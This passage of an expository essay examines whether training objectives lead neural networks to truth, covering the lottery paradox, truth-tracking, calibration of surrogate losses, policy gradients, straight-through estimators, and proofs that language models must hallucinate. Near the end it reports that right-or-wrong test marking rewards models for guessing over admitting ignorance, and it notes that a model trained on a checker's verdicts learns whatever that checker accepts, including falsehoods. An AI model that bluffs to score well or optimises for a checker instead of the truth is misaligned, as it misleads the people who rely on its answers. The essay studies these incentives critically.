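The result changes if she considers only whether her own ticket will win. "My ticket will lose" is then stable, and she believes it. So on this theory, what she believes depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that the theory may also be too sceptical for real life. Douven and Rott report that Rott calculated how often randomly assigned probabilities would produce any informative beliefs under different theories,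 and that a rival theory by Lin and Kelly produced them much more often than Leitgeb's.

A third reply, favoured by Jeffrey, is to do without outright belief. A person can decide whether to buy a ticket by using the 0.999 probability that it will lose, without believing outright that it will. But this is awkward wherever people reason in steps. A mathematician who has proved a lemma relies on it fully in the next step. If she were only 0.99 sure of each of a hundred independent steps, her confidence in the whole proof would be about 0.37.

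A classifier with a cut-off at 0.99 is a Lockean believer, so it has the same problem. If its credences about a thousand-ticket lottery are right, it will label "this ticket will lose" as true for every ticket, and also label "some ticket will win" as true. Of its thousand verdicts about single tickets, 999 will be correct, but its verdicts will be jointly inconsistent, as would those of a person with the same credences and cut-off. The Lockean reply seems the most natural one for such a system, as long as nobody combines its verdicts in an argument as if they were proved.

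### Degrees of confidence and degrees of truth

Some people would avoid the difficulty by letting truth come in degrees, as fuzzy logic does for vague claims. If a cup of tea is lukewarm, "the tea is hot" might be true to degree 0.6. This differs from a credence of 0.6 that a hidden coin shows heads, which reflects uncertainty that looking at the coin would remove. "The tea is hot" might still be true only to degree 0.6 for someone who knows the tea's exact temperature and has nothing left to find out.

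Degrees of truth also combine differently from credences. In the most common fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, so the conjunction of a half-true claim and its half-true negation is also half true. But someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails on the same coin toss must give "heads and tails" a credence of 0.

An output of 0.6 does not by itself show whether it is a degree of truth or a probability. If engineers train a network on fuzzy labels of 0.6, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at the output is p − 0.6. If they instead use ordinary labels, of which 60% are 1 and 40% are 0, the average slope is also p − 0.6. Since the training is the same on average, whether the network has learned how hot the tea is or how likely the coin is to show heads depends only on what the labels mean.

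Changing the theory of truth can change the laws for credences, but accuracy is still measured against truth values. Some logics have a third value, "neither", for claims that are neither true nor false. The philosopher Robbie Williams argues that the ideal credence in such a claim is 0. If P is neither true nor false, then so is not-P, and the ideal credences in the two add up to 0 instead of 1.

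### Truth-tracking

Someone who glances at a stopped clock at exactly three o'clock and becomes certain that it is three has a perfect accuracy score. But she has not learned the time, because she would have believed the same thing at four. Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) generalizes this into an account of knowledge, in which a person knows that P if P is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. The last two conditions make up truth-tracking.

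A more accurate belief can track the truth less well. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, the owner of a losing ticket goes by the odds and has a credence of 0.999 that it has lost. Her neighbour reads the winning number in a newspaper and has a credence of only 0.99, because newspapers sometimes contain misprints. The owner has the better accuracy score. But if the ticket had won, she would have been just as confident that it had lost, while the neighbour would probably have read that it had won. A loss computed on actual cases therefore measures how close the answers were to the truth, but not what they would have been if the facts had been different.

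Nozick added a qualification because of his own example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her the worry, and she would still believe it. Nozick replied that we should hold her method fixed. If her grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

Other counterexamples are harder to answer. Saul Kripke imagined a district full of fake barns, none of which is red, and a traveller who happens to look at a real red barn. If there were no red barn there, he would not believe that there was one, so he tracks "that is a red barn". But if there were no barn there, he might be looking at a white fake, so he does not track "that is a barn". On Nozick's account, the traveller knows that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn. Nozick accepted that one can know a claim without knowing what follows from it,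 but this is hard to believe.

Ernest Sosa's case shows that tracking can also be too demanding. Someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. She would still believe this if the bag had snagged, but she surely knows where it is going. The tracking test is also empty in mathematics, since nobody can say what would be the case if 7 were not prime.

So truth-tracking is not a satisfactory definition of knowledge. It is still useful to ask whether a network's answer to an ordinary factual question tracks the truth, provided that one considers the training data as well as the network. If Australia had a different capital, people would have written different sentences, and a model trained on them would give a different answer. For a popular myth, people would have written much the same sentences whether it was true or false, so the model would probably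 give the same answer either way.

### The pragmatist reply

A pragmatist may object that this asks for too much, because successful prediction is all there is to want. Bikić and Mukherjee give the example of someone who sets her clock forward to avoid being late. Her false belief about the time gets her what she wants, so they consider its "logical value" irrelevant. But setting the clock forward helps her only because there is a correct time for it to run ahead of. Joyce similarly replies that judging beliefs by the behaviour they produce seems clearly different from judging them by their agreement with the facts, and that a pragmatist has to explain this impression away.

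A more careful pragmatism values credences for the decisions they lead to. Suppose you may pay a price t for a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true, and you buy whenever your credence c is above t. If the claim is true, you miss a gain of 1 − t at every price above c, and your average loss over all prices from 0 to 1 is (1 − c)²/2. If the claim is false, you lose t at every price below c, and your average loss is c²/2. In both cases, this is half the Brier score. Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein proved much more general results in which averaging over possible decisions leads to proper scoring rules. So even someone who cares only about success has a reason to want credences close to the truth values, because those values determine whether the bets pay.

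### What a loss function may leave out

Joyce regards accuracy as one virtue among several. He also wants beliefs to be informative, simple, coherent, well justified and causally connected to the world. The total Brier penalty gives a reason to have fewer opinions. Someone with credence 0.5 in both P and not-P has a penalty of 0.50, and she can reduce it to 0.25 by dropping her opinion about not-P. Taking the average penalty instead does not help much, because a person whose only opinion is complete certainty in a tautology has an average penalty of zero.

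Graham Oddie considers a different sense of closeness to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. One person is certain that it has two, and another divides her confidence equally between two and three. Oddie thinks the first person is closer to the truth, but the Brier score gives the first person a worse penalty, 2 compared with 1.5. Joyce discusses a similar case, in which Kepler's slightly wrong elliptical orbit for the Earth seems better than Copernicus's circle. He replies that Kepler's advantage is the many other true beliefs that his theory supports. This reply works for Kepler, but it is less obvious what other truths the belief in two stars would support.

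Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, applies such distinctions to loss functions. He separates final values such as truth, knowledge and understanding, which researchers want for their own sake, from instrumental values such as predictive accuracy. His example of a deliberate trade-off is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. The main part of its loss is the average distance between the predicted and true positions of atoms. Nothing in the loss concerns the forces that fold the protein or why it folds so quickly, although biologists want to know both.

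Boge does not find this very worrying, partly because AlphaFold2 may have learned some of the missing physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it decoy structures and single sequences, without the evolutionary information it usually relies on. Its confidence still correlated strongly with how close each decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, which is lowest near the protein's natural shape.

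He is more worried when nobody notices the mismatch. Particle physicists trained networks called autoencoders to compress and rebuild images of ordinary particle jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They hoped a badly rebuilt image would point to unknown physics, and several early results were promising. Finke and colleagues then swapped the roles of the ordinary and unusual images, and the method stopped working. The unusual images in the earlier tests had been more complex, with more bright pixels. The loss was mean squared error, which falls fastest when a network concentrates on rebuilding bright pixels, so a network could reach a low loss without learning what made a jet unusual.

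## Mathematical results on training towards a yes-or-no target

A network can reach a low loss without learning what its builders wanted, as physicists found when they trained autoencoders on particle jets. When the builders want a yes-or-no answer, mathematicians can say fairly exactly how far a low loss leads to correct answers. The result depends on how training deals with the zero-one loss, which is flat and so gives no slope to follow. Engineers can replace that loss with a smooth one, sample answers from the network and reinforce those that a judge accepts, add noise to the network's scores, or treat a jump as if it had a slope.

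### When a surrogate loss leads to the right verdicts

Here, true statements have the label +1 and false ones −1. The network outputs a score f and classifies a statement as true if f is positive. The margin m is the label times the score, so it is positive when the classification is right and negative when it is wrong. A surrogate loss φ assigns a penalty to each margin. Cross-entropy on a logistic output becomes φ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), known as the logistic loss, and squared error becomes (1 − m)².

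In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out which surrogates lead to the right verdicts. If a network cannot tell apart the statements in a group, and a share η of them is true, then giving them all the score f results in an average loss of ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f). The surrogate φ is "classification-calibrated" if, whenever η differs from one half, the lowest average loss possible with a score of zero or the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest possible with any score.

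With the logistic loss and η = 0.7, the best score is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which gives an average loss of 0.611. The best score that isn't positive is 0, which gives an average loss of 0.693. So the score that minimises the loss on this group also gives the most accurate verdict, "true". That verdict is wrong for 30% of the group, but no verdict could do better without more information.

Their theorem extends this from one group to whole problems. A surrogate is calibrated if and only if, for every distribution of examples, driving its average value to the lowest possible level also drives the error rate as low as possible. A wrong verdict on a group adds |2η − 1| to that group's error rate, and if the surrogate is calibrated it also adds some positive amount of loss, so the extra errors must vanish as the extra loss does. If the surrogate is not calibrated, there is a group on which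 scores of the wrong sign get arbitrarily close to the best loss, so the loss can approach its optimum while the verdict stays wrong.

A second theorem covers convex losses, whose graphs never bend downwards. A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero, where the verdict changes, and has a negative slope there. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above, which is not calibrated because it has a kink at zero. For any group with η between ⅓ and ⅔, the best score under this loss is exactly 0. A network that minimised it perfectly would therefore give the same score to a group that is 40% true and one that is 60% true, and get one of them wrong. A convex loss can have kinks elsewhere and still be calibrated, as with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which has one at a margin of 1.

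Smooth losses, however, give a weaker guarantee about the error rate. With the hinge loss, the extra error rate is never more than the extra loss, but with squared error it can be as much as the square root of the extra loss. An extra loss of 0.01 therefore allows up to 0.1 of extra error, and guaranteeing at most 0.01 of extra error requires an extra loss of 0.0001. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, proved that this square-root rate holds when the extra loss is near zero for the smooth losses in common use, including cross-entropy with softmax.

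The square root describes the worst case, in which many groups are close to half true and half false. If the labels are reliable and the input determines them, a wrong verdict means the model gave the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy loss on that example is at least −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.693, and an average loss of 0.007 means at most about 1% of the verdicts are wrong.

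### Four points that least squares gets wrong

The calibration theorem assumes that training can produce any function. Real training is limited to a class of functions, such as straight lines or networks of a certain size, so the guarantee can fail.

Suppose the inputs −1 and 0 have the label −1, and the inputs 1 and 20 have the label +1. A cutoff at 0.5 separates the two labels. But if the model must be a straight line, the one with the smallest squared error is f(x) = −0.364 + 0.0728x, which gives the input 1 a score of −0.291 and so the wrong label. The table compares this line with two functions that classify every point correctly.

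| Input | Label | Least-squares line | The line 2x − 1 | Network with two rectifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.437 | −3 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.364 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.291 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | +1 | 1.093 | 39 | 1 |
| Total squared error | | 2.40 | 1,448 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem comes from the distant point at 20, not from the choice of loss or the optimisation, since squared error is calibrated and the least-squares line is its exact minimum among straight lines. A line steep enough to separate 0 from 1 must be very high at 20, and squared error penalises a score of 39 for being far from the target of 1, although the yes-or-no answer is right. Even the best line that crosses zero at 0.5 has a total squared error of 2.74.

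The network in the last column computes −1 + 2r(x) − 2r(x − 1), where r is the rectifier. It rises between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, so it can match all four labels exactly. In this richer class, a network with the lowest squared error also makes the fewest mistakes, as expected from the theorem.

Even a straight line classifies all four points correctly when trained with the logistic loss. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the large score at 20 adds almost nothing to it. The scores 4(x − 0.5) have a total logistic loss of about 0.26. Steeper lines can bring the total arbitrarily close to zero, while any line that misclassifies a point has a loss of at least 0.693 from that point alone. Gradient descent on this loss must therefore end up with a line that separates the points.

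The logistic loss can also fail when the model class is too limited. *EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives an example in which the model's score is x − b and only the threshold b can be learned. The inputs −0.25 and 0 have the label −1 and the input 0.25 has the label +1, so any threshold between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three correctly. The logistic loss is lowest at b = 0.7, where the model labels all three points −1. The example depends on the fixed slope, because a model that could also learn the slope would separate the points, just as with the four points above.

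Mao and colleagues prefer guarantees that apply to a particular class of functions. Their guarantees include a "minimizability gap", which is the lowest average loss within the class minus the average loss if a different function from the class could be chosen for each input. In the four-point example, a line can match any single label exactly, so the second average is 0 and the gap is 2.40/4, or 0.60. By the square-root rule, that allows an error rate of up to 0.77, while the actual rate is 0.25. The guarantee still holds, but it is too weak to be useful. The gap disappears if the class contains all functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) includes bounds of this type for networks with one hidden layer, under an adversarial version of the zero-one loss that counts a verdict as wrong if a small change to the input could make it wrong.

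The perceptron rule, an old training rule, doesn't need a smooth loss. It changes the weights only when a verdict is wrong, adding the label times the input to the slope of the line and the label to its intercept. If it starts from zero, counts a score of zero as a mistake and goes through the four points in order, it reaches the line 2x − 1 after three corrections. Lukas, in personal notes on machine learning, explains that the rule keeps correcting until no training point is wrong, provided that some line separates them, but that a single extra point can move the line a long way. A yes-or-no verdict is enough because the input determines which way to move each weight. The rule doesn't specify how to adjust the earlier layers of a deeper network, which backpropagation was designed to do.

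### Sampling answers and reinforcing the accepted ones

A surrogate loss needs the right answer for each training example. Sometimes nobody can supply that, but a judge can say whether a proposed answer is right. Let π(s) be the probability that the network gives the answer s, and let T(s) be 1 if the judge accepts s and 0 otherwise. The probability that the network's answer passes is

E[T(s)] = Σ π(s)T(s),

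where the sum runs over all possible answers. The verdict on a particular answer does not change when the weights do. Only π(s) does, so the gradient, written ∇, is

∇E[T(s)] = Σ T(s)∇π(s).

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(s) = ∇π(s)/π(s), so one can replace ∇π(s) with π(s)∇log π(s):

∇E[T(s)] = Σ π(s)T(s)∇log π(s) = E[T(s)∇log π(s)].

The last expression is an average over the network's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling. Researchers call this the score-function gradient, or the policy gradient in reinforcement learning, where the policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The program samples an answer and submits it to the judge. If the judge accepts the answer, the program raises its log-probability by backpropagation, as if the answer had been the target text. If the judge rejects it, the program does nothing. T can be any procedure that returns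 yes or no, because the method never differentiates it.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A is right, and the network gives A with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is a single adjustable number. The probability of a right answer has slope p(1 − p) with respect to θ. Estimating this slope from sampled answers gives the same result on average. The network gives A with probability p, which contributes 1 − p, the slope of log p. It gives B the rest of the time, which contributes nothing because the slope is multiplied by the verdict, 0. The average is p(1 − p).

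This answers line 3 of the differentiability argument, the claim that training must replace truth with a graded quantity. Here the quantity that changes smoothly is the probability that the judge accepts the network's answer. If the judge accepts exactly the true answers, this is the probability that the network answers truly, and it is highest when the network always does. The formula works equally well for a judge who accepts falsehoods, and language models trained on the verdicts of automatic checkers depend in the same way on what their checkers accept.

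Training on the verdict destroys the network's credence, which cross-entropy preserves. If the network says "true" with probability p, its chance of a wrong answer is |y − p| (where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false), which is not a proper score. For a group of statements of which 70% are true, training on the verdict drives p to 1, whereas cross-entropy would settle at 0.7. In Joyce's terms, the verdict trains the network to guess, while cross-entropy trains it to estimate.

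Sampling is the larger problem. If p is one in a million, 1,000 samples will contain 0.001 successes on average. In about 999 of every 1,000 such batches, every verdict is 0, so the estimated gradient is also 0. The rare batch with a success gives a slope a thousand times too large, which makes the estimate correct on average. For the same θ, cross-entropy with a known label has a slope of 1 − p, or nearly 1, compared with about 0.000001 for the policy gradient. The label provides the right answer even if the network would almost never produce it, whereas a judge can only confirm an answer already proposed.

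Sampling also adds noise when successes are common. At p = 0.5, the true slope is 0.25, but the estimate from a single sample is either 0.5 or 0. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the verdict. This leaves the average estimate unchanged because the probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(s) zero. With a baseline of 0.5, sampling A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and sampling B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), so both estimates equal 0.25. No baseline can fix the one-in-a-million case, because almost every sample is B and gives no information about whether A would have succeeded.

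Computing the average exactly is infeasible for long answers, because there are about 10^94 possible 20-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000. Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, note that the sampled gradient is unbiased, meaning right on average, but that reducing its noise takes many samples, each with its own forward and backward pass. According to Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, stochastic gradient methods converge to a stationary point if the objective is smooth, the steps shrink suitably and the noise is bounded. The slope is zero at a stationary point, but the point need not be the best one.

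### Smoothing the verdict with randomness

The zero-one loss is a step function only when it is computed on a fixed list of examples. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is "yes" above 0.3, and a classifier outputs "yes" above a threshold t between 0 and 1. For any single input, a tiny change in t almost never changes the output. But the classifier is wrong exactly on the inputs between t and 0.3, so its overall accuracy is 1 − |t − 0.3|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the peak.

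In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) trained a network directly on its exact accuracy. The task was to report which of three random numbers is the second largest, and the network had only three hidden units, too few to solve it perfectly. The network is linear within each of at most 512 regions of input space, so Wu could calculate its exact accuracy from the areas these regions cut out of a sphere. He started with a network already trained on cross-entropy until it stopped improving. Gradient ascent on exact accuracy then raised the accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while cross-entropy got worse. Training on a steep, smooth approximation to the zero-one loss raised accuracy by 0.93 percentage points.

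The experiment shows that classification accuracy can serve as the training objective, and that training with cross-entropy had left accuracy lower than it could have been. Training directly on accuracy is also fragile. Accuracy fell to 83.1% with longer training, and the number of regions can double with every extra unit at each step. The averaging would not help with text either, because each string has its own probability mass and accuracy still changes in jumps.

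EXACT puts the randomness into the model's output by adding normally distributed noise to its scores, and the training maximises the probability that the correct class has the highest score. In the three-point example, the chance of a right verdict at the input 0.25 becomes Φ((0.25 − b)/σ), where σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Because Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the total now has a slope in b.

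The amount of noise matters. At σ = 1, the expected accuracy is highest near b = 2, where the noise-free model labels every point −1. At σ = 0.5 the best threshold is about 0.54, which is still wrong. At σ = 0.25 it is about 0.19, which classifies all three points correctly, and as the noise shrinks further it approaches 0.125, the middle of the gap. But with tiny noise, a model that started at b = 0.7 would have almost no slope to follow. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore begin with large noise, reduce it gradually, and remove it when the model is in use.

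The results with EXACT are good but not dramatic. Linear models trained with it had the highest accuracy on the training examples, alone or tied, on nine of ten tabular datasets. On new examples, they had the highest accuracy, alone or tied, on six datasets, and a standard logistic regression program did on seven. With one common optimiser, EXACT scored 96.33% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against 95.54% for cross-entropy. With another, cross-entropy scored about one percentage point higher. EXACT had the highest accuracy in seven of twelve such comparisons on images.

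EXACT and the policy gradient maximise the same thing, the expected verdict of a random system. EXACT uses the known shape of the noise, and in a test with ten classes its gradient estimates had an error about ten times smaller than those from sampling. But it needs the correct class for every example, and the computation grows with the square of the number of classes. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, that square is 2.5 billion, so this form of the method would be poorly suited to next-word prediction.

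### Made-up slopes for hard choices

Some networks contain units that make yes-or-no choices, for example by outputting either 0 or 1. The slope through such a unit is zero or undefined, so backpropagation cannot adjust the layers before it. A straight-through estimator makes the hard choice on the forward pass and uses the slope of a smooth function instead on the backward pass. Shah and colleagues call this the dominant way of training networks with discrete variables.

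The substituted slope can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit outputs z = 1 with probability p and z = 0 otherwise, and the rest of the network gives a loss of (z − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for z = 0 and 0.3025 for z = 1, so the best p is 0. If p = σ(θ), the true slope of the expected loss with respect to θ is p(1 − p) times the 0.1 difference between these losses. At p = 0.3 the slope is +0.021, so gradient descent should lower p.

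The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at the chosen z, which is 1.1 at z = 1 and −0.9 at z = 0. At p = 0.3 the average slope is 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.30, and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives −0.063. So on average training raises p, which settles around 0.45, with an expected loss of 0.2475, although a loss of 0.2025 was possible. Averaging more samples wouldn't help, because the average itself is wrong. The estimator would be exact if the loss were linear in z, so the bias comes from the loss's curvature between 0 and 1, where z never falls.

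There is no general guarantee that this works, and engineers choose the smooth function largely by experiment. Shah and colleagues separated the randomness of the choices from the spread of the made-up slope over the alternatives, two settings that earlier versions had tied together. In a network with two layers of 200 yes-or-no units that classified pictures of clothing, the best values were 0.1 for the randomness and 0.7 for the spread. When they trained a network to compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits through a few discrete choices, the older versions failed to converge reliably even after extensive tuning.

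Straight-through estimators also need a slope from whatever comes after the hard choice, so they suit a network with discrete parts and a differentiable loss at the end. They can't be used to learn directly from a judge who returns only "accepted" or "rejected", because that verdict has no slope with respect to the answer. The policy gradient applies in that case.

### How hard it is to find the best weights

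Calibration theorems describe what happens at the lowest loss, but training may never get there. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that deciding whether any weights bring a network's total error down to a given threshold is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems, called ∃R-complete, are at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe they are harder.

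The proof turns equations into training examples. Suppose an input passes through a weight y to a hidden unit and then through a weight z to the output, and each unit returns its input unchanged. An example with input 1 and target 1 then has zero error only if yz = 1. If two inputs feed one output with total weights x and y, an example with both inputs at 1 and a target of 0 has zero error only if x + y = 0. Combining enough such pieces gives a network and a set of examples that the network can fit perfectly if and only if the equations have a solution.

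The result holds for any loss that is zero exactly when the outputs equal the targets, including squared error, so replacing the zero-one loss with a smooth one does not remove the difficulty. For linear classifiers, the right smooth loss does help. Wu mentions that maximising their classification accuracy on a finite set of examples is NP-hard, whereas their logistic loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

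Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose network architectures that are especially hard to train, required the exact optimum where engineers would accept an approximate one, and assumed exact arithmetic. They also suggest that their result explains why backpropagation trains networks better than the standard tools for NP-complete problems, since those tools search among discrete options and this problem is continuous. That explanation is plausible, but a worst-case theorem cannot establish it.

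The theorem implies rather little about truth, because its targets are just numbers and it holds whether the labels are true, false or random. It applies to every training method, including the evolutionary search that the *Notes* essays recommend, so it cannot show that gradients in particular keep a network from the truth. It also leaves open whether good weights exist for any given task, and a specific task may be easy, as it was for the one-weight rectifier network that reached the exact truth values in three updates.

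## Proofs that text or a probe cannot settle truth

The theorem of Abrahamsen and colleagues applies whether or not training uses gradients, but other impossibility results may not. Some concern language models that learn from text, and one concerns probes, small classifiers that read a property such as truth from a network's internal activations. If a proof depends on a smooth loss or smooth weights, its conclusion might not apply to other ways of training. Otherwise, the limit also applies to evolutionary search, and often to people.

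### Two worlds with the same text

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, starts from the correspondence theory, on which a sentence is true if the state of the world it describes obtains. He defines a reference map R, which takes each string of words to the state it describes, and a valuation V, which assigns that state 1 if it obtains and 0 if it does not. Many valuations are possible, and V₀ is the one that describes the actual world. A language model is "factual" if V₀(R(y)) = 1 for every string y it outputs.

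He proves (Theorem 4.5) that the string to which a trained model assigns the highest probability, given its training text and a prompt, need not be true. The proof uses two valuations, one that makes the output y true and one that makes it false. The model has access to neither, so it outputs y in both cases, and the second valuation may be the actual one.

Suppose a ship sank in 1850, and the only records are letters from the surviving crew, who all blame a storm. In one world there was a storm, and in another the crew sank the ship for the insurance and agreed on a story. The letters and everything later written about them are word for word the same in both worlds. Training on this text with the same settings and random numbers produces the same weights, so the model gives the same explanation in both worlds. If it blames a storm, it is right in only one. Hedging can't guarantee a Brier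 penalty below 0.25, because a credence of 0.5 in the storm has a penalty of 0.25 in either world, and any other credence does worse in one of them.

The proof treats the model only as a function from a text and a prompt to a string, so it does not depend on gradients and applies equally to a lookup table. It also applies to a historian who has read all the letters and nothing else.

The proof is sound, but Bouyamourn goes further and concludes that truth is an "unidentified nuisance parameter". A parameter is unidentified if different values of it would produce the same distribution of data. He shows that the facts can affect the model only through the text, but the text often depends on the facts, as it does for the capital of Australia. In his example, a model trained on a particular corpus might assign the highest probability to "Donald Trump won the 2020 Presidential election", although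 Joe Biden won. That could happen, but the text is still evidence of who won.

How much a text tells a reader depends on how much more likely the text is in one world than in the other. In the ship example, the letters are equally likely in both worlds, so they carry no information about the cause. If the existing text about the election is 1,000 times more likely given a Biden victory, a reader who began 50% confident that Biden won should end about 99.9% confident. The theorem rules out a guarantee of truth, but Bouyamourn notes that it does not mean language models always hallucinate.

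Bouyamourn's Theorem 4.6 covers the case where every training sentence is true. Suppose the corpus correctly records that Anna plays the cello and Boris the viola, and the model writes that Clara plays the violin. This isn't a paraphrase of anything in the corpus, so two valuations (assignments of truth values to sentences) can agree on every training sentence and disagree about Clara. Bouyamourn notes that a model's skill at producing new sentences makes such errors more likely.

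Bouyamourn's remedy is a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. A language model proposes a sentence, and a program prints it only if it paraphrases something in a verified set of evidence. Otherwise the program prints "I don't know". The evidence can come from an encyclopedia or from a vision network that turns images into sentences. The system can therefore assert only what somebody has verified or a sensor has recorded, and he expects this to limit it more than the model's size does.

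### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study how often a model must produce false claims about arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains at most one such claim and that all of these claims are true. False claims of this kind far outnumber true ones, and the training data give no reason to prefer one unseen claim to another.

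Suppose a source has produced 100 statements of people's birthdays, 80 about people it mentions repeatedly and 20 about people it mentions once. The Good-Turing method estimates how often the next statement will be about somebody new by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the person still appears in the other 99. The person is missing in 20 cases, so the estimate is 20%. A model that matches the source must therefore put about 20% of its probability on people it has never seen. It has no information about their birthdays, so 364/365 of that probability goes to wrong dates.

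A model could avoid these errors by only repeating its training statements. It would then give them all of its probability, although they make up only about 80% of what the source produces. Kalai and Vempala call such a model miscalibrated. In a calibrated model, the claims that it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source. Their Corollary 1 holds for any learning algorithm. With a probability of at least 99%, the rate of hallucination is at least

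M − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true claims ÷ false claims) − 6.2/√n,

where M is the share of the n training documents whose fact appears exactly once. With M at 20%, a million documents, a million false claims for every true one and perfect calibration, the bound is just over 19%. The result gives no reason for a model to invent book titles, since most publications appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that other causes, such as limited capacity, may explain those errors.

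The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues connects generating text with judging it. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test draws half its statements from the training source, which contains no errors, and half at random from E. The language model acts as the judge, accepting a statement if its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. In the version without prompts, their Theorem 1 is

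err ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the source.

Twice the judge's error rate is the share of E that it wrongly accepts plus the share of the source that it wrongly rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the first share is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The second share is within δ of the model's total probability for rejected statements. That total consists of the probability of rejected errors and the probability of rejected valid statements, which have at most 1/|E| each and so at most |V|/|E| altogether. Twice the judge's error rate is therefore at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, where err is the probability that the model generates any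 error. So a calibrated model that doesn't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

Differentiability enters the paper only in the explanation of why δ is small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 80% of the source and the model gives them 90%. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at s = 1 is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Lowering s therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent will close the gap in any network flexible enough to make this adjustment. The gap must also be zero if such a network reaches the lowest loss by another method, so the errors come from fitting the source, and the derivative only locates the minimum.

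One of their examples is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two and which engineers can fit just by counting. It must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time.

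For arbitrary facts, Theorem 2 gives the exact form of the 20% rule for birthdays. With at least 99% probability, any algorithm trained on N examples has an error rate of at least

sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Birthdays have 364 wrong answers. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. A matching result shows that some calibrated algorithm does about as well as the bound allows, so the limit isn't much too pessimistic.

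Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models fitted to text in this way. A system that answered from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Their claim fits the finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

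*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that hallucination is an inevitable consequence of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It cites a proof by Xu and colleagues, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises as showing that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. The proof depends on a language model being a computable function, which means it cannot learn every other computable function. But every program is a computable function, including the database with its calculator, so the proof isn't specific to transformers or gradient descent.

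Some later theoretical results are positive. In one setting, a learner sees valid strings from an unknown language one at a time, never sees a string marked as invalid, and must eventually produce only new valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable collection of possible languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm succeeds after finitely many errors. Some larger collections are also possible if errors may continue forever but become vanishingly rare. So a learner can sometimes succeed without labels for falsehood. However, Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. *Innovation* (2026) stays closer to the original setting and adds new lower bounds on the hallucination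 rate.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Engineers continue to train models after pretraining, partly to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Their Observation 1 is that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

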